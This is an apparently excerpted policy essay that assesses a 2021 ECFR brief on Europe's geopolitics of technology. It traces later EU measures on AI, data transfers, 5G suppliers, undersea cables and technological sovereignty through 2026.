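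The documents are good evidence that most governments gave economics ministries the lead on AI and did not publicly link it to power. They are much weaker evidence that governments had not thought about the link, or that they felt less urgency than Brussels, as Franke and Torreblanca suggest. Testing those claims would have required interviews with officials, defence budgets or separate papers from defence and foreign ministries.

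### What Europeans think

After noting that others equate AI with power, Franke and Torreblanca write that the EU, "and most Europeans, do not think in these terms". They cite no poll to support the claim about most Europeans, but they may have meant policymakers, since the next sentences are about Brussels and national governments.

Franke's parliamentary study cites an EU-wide Eurobarometer survey from 2021. Only 11% of respondents named risks from technologies as one of the main global challenges for the future of the EU, which put the answer second to last. This suggests that few people were worried, but the question was about risk, so someone could believe that AI decides the balance of power and still think that other challenges matter more.

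A more recent poll, *European Tech Insights 2025* by Spain's IE University, comes closer to the subject. It surveyed people in nine EU countries and the United Kingdom. Of the respondents, 69.6% favoured Europe-wide rules to limit exports of sensitive technologies "like chips, AI or advanced software" to rival countries. Support ranged from about 61% in the most hesitant southern countries to 79.5% in Sweden. A smaller majority, 60.8%, agreed that EU funds for civilian technologies such as AI should also be available when those technologies have military applications. Poles were the most favourable, at 80.8%, while 61.7% of Italians were against. The wording probably raised support, because the answer offered was "Yes, if it strengthens Europe's security".

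Most of the same people (71%) preferred to keep public spending on priorities such as education or healthcare rather than invest more in AI to stay competitive. When IE University asked which goal mattered most for Europe's technological future, 42.3% chose security against geopolitical threats and 21.9% chose global leadership.

By 2025, most respondents were willing to treat AI as a strategic good that Europe might have to keep from its rivals, which is hard to reconcile with the remark in the brief. The remark may still have been right when Franke and Torreblanca made it in 2021, because Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine or Trump's return to office could have changed people's minds between then and the poll.

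### National strategies in 2025 and 2026

Some governments now give the foreign policy side of AI much more attention. Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes (2026) write in *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* that the Netherlands was preparing a dedicated AI diplomacy strategy in April 2026. They did their research for the Dutch foreign ministry, whereas economics and innovation ministries had led almost all the strategies that Franke read in 2021. The Netherlands had also become known for its work on the governance of military AI, and in 2023 it co-hosted the first of a series of international summits on the responsible military use of AI, in The Hague.

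France and Denmark have taken different approaches to AI. Heijmans and colleagues credit France with a "pronounced international presence", competitive start-ups and research hubs, though it spreads responsibility for AI across existing bodies instead of having a central structure. Denmark has concentrated on using AI in its public sector in line with Danish values. It pays attention to sovereignty and risk at home but has made only limited efforts abroad. Heijmans and colleagues chose both countries for their strong AI policies or their leadership in a particular field, so the average member state may well do less.

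The change is easier to see in diplomacy than in defence. The Dutch summits are about rules for military AI, and a country can lead on rules without having worked out how its own forces will use the technology. France and the Netherlands were also the two countries that said the most about military AI in 2021, so their activity since then does not show that the others have caught up. As of 2026, even the Netherlands still had to create a government-wide structure for a comprehensive AI strategy, according to Heijmans and colleagues, who note that AI affects the economy, the military and national security.

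## The recommendations, their reception and what followed, 2021 to 2026

Franke and Torreblanca mainly want the EU to reach out to countries that might otherwise get their technology, and their rules for it, from China or the United States. Their most specific proposal is a "tech compact", a package of offers to partner countries with five parts:

- better access to the EU's digital services market, through new or existing trade agreements, for countries that comply with EU standards on data flows, privacy and AI
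- technical help for governments and parliaments that want to align their rules with the EU's
- funding guarantees for investments in connectivity
- joint positions on technical standards in international organisations
- help with cyber security and with protecting democracy

A country could, for example, write privacy and AI laws that match the EU's, and its companies could then sell digital services in Europe more easily. This benefits countries whose companies have digital services to sell, but a poorer country would probably gain more from the funding guarantees, which Franke and Torreblanca do not explicitly tie to EU standards. They do not say what the compact would cost, which countries to approach first, or which EU institution would run it.

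They also want more ambitious agreements on data privacy. The EU already had an arrangement with Japan that let personal data flow safely between the two, but Franke and Torreblanca think such bilateral deals are not enough. They propose a global privacy regime with standards that apply to most democracies. The EU would negotiate it through bodies such as the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the G20, and authoritarian governments could opt out. They call a major data agreement with the United States a key part of this, because it would reduce the differences between EU and US rules and help the two sides take on China together.

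Inside the EU, they recommend that governments keep looking for weak points in critical technologies and identify high-risk vendors, meaning suppliers that a government judges to be a security risk. They also want smaller 5G companies that specialise in software to get help to grow and work with larger European and American ones. Finally, they say the EU and its member states should work together more closely. The EU would gain from national governments' diplomatic contacts, and its rules would be more convincing abroad if they visibly worked at home.

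### Reception

Much of the early publicity came from ECFR itself. On 16 July 2021 its director, Mark Leonard, recorded a podcast episode, *The geopolitics of technology*, with Franke, Torreblanca and Marietje Schaake, international policy director at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center. They discussed whether the EU could still set its own rules for new technologies and let the rest of the world adapt. ECFR released the 36-minute episode a week later and listed the brief as further reading.

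On 26 July the journal *Le Grand Continent* published a shorter version in French and German. The English text on the ECFR website keeps the advice on high-risk vendors and the appeal to national governments, but leaves out the tech compact and both data agreements. The Spanish bank Santander posted a short, neutral summary of Franke and Torreblanca's brief on its website, which also left out the compact. People who read only these versions would have learned the brief's criticisms of European policy but missed its most detailed proposal for changing it.

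In November 2022 the think-tank GLOBSEC published a paper with the same main title as Franke and Torreblanca's. In the introduction, GLOBSEC credits the EU with "pathbreaking work on regulation" but faults it for missing the geopolitical impact of technology, using nearly the same words as Franke and Torreblanca's brief without mentioning it. GLOBSEC's advice is more protectionist, however, calling for EU policy to favour European companies over foreign ones at least as much as global competitors favour their own.

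Torreblanca continued to discuss the subject with officials and companies. He spoke about technological sovereignty at a 2022 conference alongside an Italian foreign ministry official, Google Italy's head of public policy and a former NATO assistant secretary general, according to the programme in ECFR's *European Strategic Sovereignty and technological challenges* (2022). This shows that he had access to policymakers, but not that the brief changed their minds.

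There appears to be no detailed published rebuttal of the brief, and no EU law or strategy is known to credit it. In September 2024 the European Parliament's research service (EPRS) gave similar advice in *The geopolitics of technology*, recommending stronger ties with like-minded countries and more engagement with the Global South. The similarity does not prove that the brief had influence, because many people in Brussels were recommending the same things by then.

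### Torreblanca's changing view of the United States

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 at first made closer cooperation with Washington look urgent and possible. Three months later, Ringhof and Torreblanca (2022) wrote in *The geopolitics of technology* that the EU should aim for "mutually reinforced and shared technological sovereignty with its allies" rather than independence. The United States was the most important of those allies. Ringhof and Torreblanca described EU and US export controls on Russia as the first success of transatlantic technology cooperation, and wanted the Trade and Technology Council to expand to include democracies such as Japan and South Korea.

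Their eight recommendations develop several parts of the tech compact. For example, the help with cyber security becomes a global fund, and the help with democracy a second fund that would protect elections from foreign interference. The recommendations omit the offer of better access to the digital services market through trade agreements. The closest equivalent is a proposal to help partner countries obtain an "adequacy decision", the Commission's formal finding that a country protects personal data well enough for companies to transfer it there freely.

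Ringhof and Torreblanca also interviewed the heads of EU delegations, the EU's equivalent of embassies. The delegations were already doing some digital diplomacy, but often reactively and without enough expertise, money or information from Brussels. These weaknesses, which the 2021 brief had not examined, would have made a tech compact hard to deliver.

By 2024 Torreblanca was less confident about American support. He wrote ECFR's *Control-Alt-Deliver* with his colleague Giorgos Verdi before the US presidential election that November. They warned against relying too much on the Trade and Technology Council in case Washington became less cooperative, and suggested replacing American intellectual property in Europe's semiconductor industry with European alternatives. But they still wanted partners, and proposed "Tech Clubs" whose members would coordinate export controls and promise each other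 access to materials and components. Countries that shared the EU's interests could join even if they did not share its political values.

Trump returned to office in January 2025. In *Defending EU Democracy and Sovereignty from the New Geopolitics of Technology* (2025), published in the journal of the Brazilian think-tank CEBRI, Torreblanca describes three phases of American pressure on Europe. Washington first pushed Europeans to give up Chinese technology, especially in 5G. It then used their dependence on American technology to seek exemptions from EU rules for American companies. Finally, it pressed the EU to bring the rules themselves into line with American ones.

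In 2021, Franke and Torreblanca criticised governments for "refusing to make hard choices" about Chinese 5G suppliers. Torreblanca now gives a different account of the dispute, writing that decoupling from China deprived member states of "relevant technological alternatives". The loss was limited in 5G because member states could still buy from Ericsson and Nokia.

His evidence that the United States can exploit European dependence consists of several episodes, which are not all equally strong:

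- The Dutch government restricted exports of chipmaking machines by ASML, a Dutch company, after American pressure. Washington influenced a European decision, but it did not cut off anything Europeans needed.
- In September 2022 Elon Musk ordered restrictions on Ukraine's access to Starlink, the satellite network that its armed forces used for communications. Musk said he feared nuclear escalation. The decision was a private one, which shows the danger of relying on a single company more than the danger of relying on the US government.
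- After the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague, the court's prosecutor lost access to Microsoft email. Torreblanca writes that the US government forced the company to withdraw the service.

The Microsoft case comes closest to the withholding of technology that Franke and Torreblanca warned about in 2021. It affected one official rather than a whole country, but a government or hospital could lose a service in the same way.

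Torreblanca concludes that the EU is now more vulnerable to the United States than to China because it depends far more on American technology. He repeats the brief's warning about "digital colonies", but his main concern is now an ally. He wants the EU to assess the security risks of American cloud services, platforms and data infrastructure, as it has already done with Chinese suppliers, because American law can also reach beyond US borders. This would extend the idea of a high-risk vendor to companies that most European governments use every day.

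Torreblanca also thinks regulation is not enough on its own, because the EU has little room for manoeuvre without credible alternative infrastructure. He still wants the EU to enforce its digital laws against large American companies. He argues that giving way would confirm that dependence leads to political subordination, and so invite more pressure. This is plausible, but he does not compare it with the risk that Washington would retaliate in trade or defence, where Europe also depends on the United States.

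Torreblanca repeats most of the argument in a version for the Spanish defence ministry's strategic studies institute (Torreblanca 2026, in *Power, Geopolitics, Sovereignty and Technology*). The Brazilian article sets out four areas for action: European capabilities, resistance to coercion, the defence of democracy and international alliances. The Spanish paper has only the first three. This may be because an article for Brazilians had good reason to discuss cooperation with Brazil. Even so, outreach to partners, which was central to the 2021 brief, is no longer a main heading in the Spanish paper.

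### Offers to partner countries

The EU has adopted much of the tech compact, though in separate programmes. In December 2021 it announced the Global Gateway, which aims to mobilise up to €300 billion for digital and other infrastructure abroad as an alternative to China's Belt and Road Initiative. It also launched a digital partnership with Japan and negotiated others with Singapore and South Korea. All three are wealthy countries with strong technology industries, not the countries most likely to depend on China for lack of alternatives.

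Torreblanca and Verdi wrote in their 2024 ECFR paper that the Global Gateway and similar initiatives had not yet produced "concrete accomplishments". An internal Commission review leaked in April 2024 found that the effort was "spread too thinly across many fronts". Most of the Global Gateway's main digital projects were about connectivity, with far less investment in AI, semiconductors or quantum technology. The brief had the same gap, because its funding guarantees were also for connectivity. Torreblanca and Verdi feared that China would build its own advanced systems on basic networks the EU had paid for.

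In June 2025 the Commission and the high representative published an international digital strategy. It includes a "Tech Business Offer", which combines public and private investment in areas such as AI, secure connectivity and digital public services for partner countries. The offer is the nearest the EU has come to a single tech compact, but it matches the trade side of the brief's proposal less closely, because it concentrates on investment and does not promise better market access in return for adopting EU standards.

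### Data transfers

The EU and the United States did reach a data agreement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the Commission approved in July 2023. It replaced one that the EU's Court of Justice had struck down in July 2020 because US intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data. American companies that sign up to the framework's privacy principles can receive personal data from the EU, and Europeans can complain about surveillance to a special US review court.

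The agreement is narrower and less secure than the one Franke and Torreblanca wanted. It makes data transfers lawful without requiring the United States to adopt a general privacy law like the GDPR, and its limits on surveillance depend on an executive order that a president can revoke. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, who then appealed.

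The global privacy regime remains a proposal. The OECD took a small step towards it in December 2022, when its members adopted a declaration on government access to personal data that companies hold. The declaration is not binding and sets out principles that the members already shared.

### 5G suppliers and undersea cables

The EU has moved slowly towards the firmer position on 5G that Franke and Torreblanca recommended. The 5G Toolbox was voluntary, but in January 2026 the Commission proposed binding rules that would require mobile operators to remove key equipment from suppliers that the EU designates as high-risk. The proposal suggests that the Commission did not expect national governments to complete the removal on their own. It also supports the brief's point that EU policy needs the member states' support.

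Evidence for the concern about undersea cables has grown since 2021. Ships damaged several cables in the Baltic Sea in 2023 and 2024, in some cases by dragging their anchors. European governments suspected Russian sabotage, but investigators have had difficulty proving intent. The Commission responded in February 2025 with an action plan to prevent, detect and repair damage and to deter attacks. None of these incidents was the catastrophe that Franke and Torreblanca had feared, because operators could reroute traffic while they made repairs.

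### The AI Act at home and abroad

The AI Act became law in August 2024. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its obligations for companies that make general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

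Franke and Torreblanca had predicted that the Brussels effect "will not easily repeat itself", and for AI they were largely right. According to the 2024 ECFR paper, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan chose different approaches from the EU's to encourage innovation. Torreblanca and Verdi expected other countries to diverge too, either for the same reason or because they could not afford to run such a complex system. South Korea is a partial exception. Its AI law took effect in January 2026 and places special duties on "high-impact" systems, much as the AI Act does on high-risk ones.

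Companies applied the GDPR's rules outside the EU, but they have not always done the same with other EU rules. Meta and Apple held back some new AI products from the EU because they were uncertain about its regulations. A company that can delay a product in Europe has less reason to redesign it for the whole world.

The EU has had some influence through negotiation, the route "Geo-tech politics" said it would have to take. The Trade and Technology Council worked on a voluntary code of conduct for AI, which the G7 later adopted. The EU also supported the Council of Europe's AI convention and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. It gained wider agreement on these texts by accepting weaker commitments from companies than the AI Act requires.

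### How much sovereignty Europe needs

In June 2026 the Commission presented the European Technological Sovereignty Package. According to *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), a paper on AI and software engineering, it was the Commission's first policy framework to treat semiconductors, cloud and AI infrastructure, and software as connected parts of one strategy. The EU's agenda on chips and cloud services now goes well beyond the 2021 brief.

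Participants in the debate disagree about how much technology Europe should produce itself and which foreign suppliers it can trust. In his recent papers, Torreblanca calls for a European industrial base wherever dependence creates economic or security risks. He takes his list of technologies from the Commission president's instructions to the commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty: supercomputing, semiconductors, cloud computing, AI, quantum computing, space technologies, the Internet of Things and genomics. His approach is selective in principle, but the list covers most of the technologies that governments consider strategic.

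The case for building so much is that an ally's policy can change after an election, while a data centre or chip factory takes years to build. A government that waits until it loses access to a service will have no replacement ready. Torreblanca accepts that European alternatives will be extremely costly and cannot guarantee sovereignty in the short term. In the meantime, he suggests stronger competition policy, trade measures that exploit the American surplus in digital services, and rules that favour European suppliers in critical sectors.

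A more selective approach would concentrate on the dependencies that another state could most easily exploit, and manage the rest. The 2024 ECFR paper leans towards this approach when it discusses "strategic interdependence". Torreblanca and Verdi pointed out that Europe had only 11% of global semiconductor production in 2023, mostly of less advanced chips, and that companies from Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could fill gaps that European ones could not. Germany's new chip plant in Dresden depends on Taiwan's TSMC, its main investor, even with €5 billion in German state aid approved by the Commission.

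Limited funding is another reason to be selective. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform, an EU scheme to invest in key technologies, was planned at €10 billion but ended up with €1.5 billion. Spreading that across eight fields would not create serious competitors to American cloud companies or Asian chipmakers.

Shared sovereignty, the aim Ringhof and Torreblanca set in 2022, would reduce the cost by letting allies specialise and supply one another. It depends on those allies keeping their promises in a crisis. Japan, South Korea and other middle powers may be safer partners than the United States if they have less leverage over Europe, but they can't supply everything Europe buys from American companies, and they also face pressure from Washington.

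Buying European hardware would also leave some dependencies in place. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* argues that computing capacity, cloud infrastructure and AI models are not enough without a strong European software engineering industry. A European data centre that runs mostly American software still needs updates and licences from the United States.
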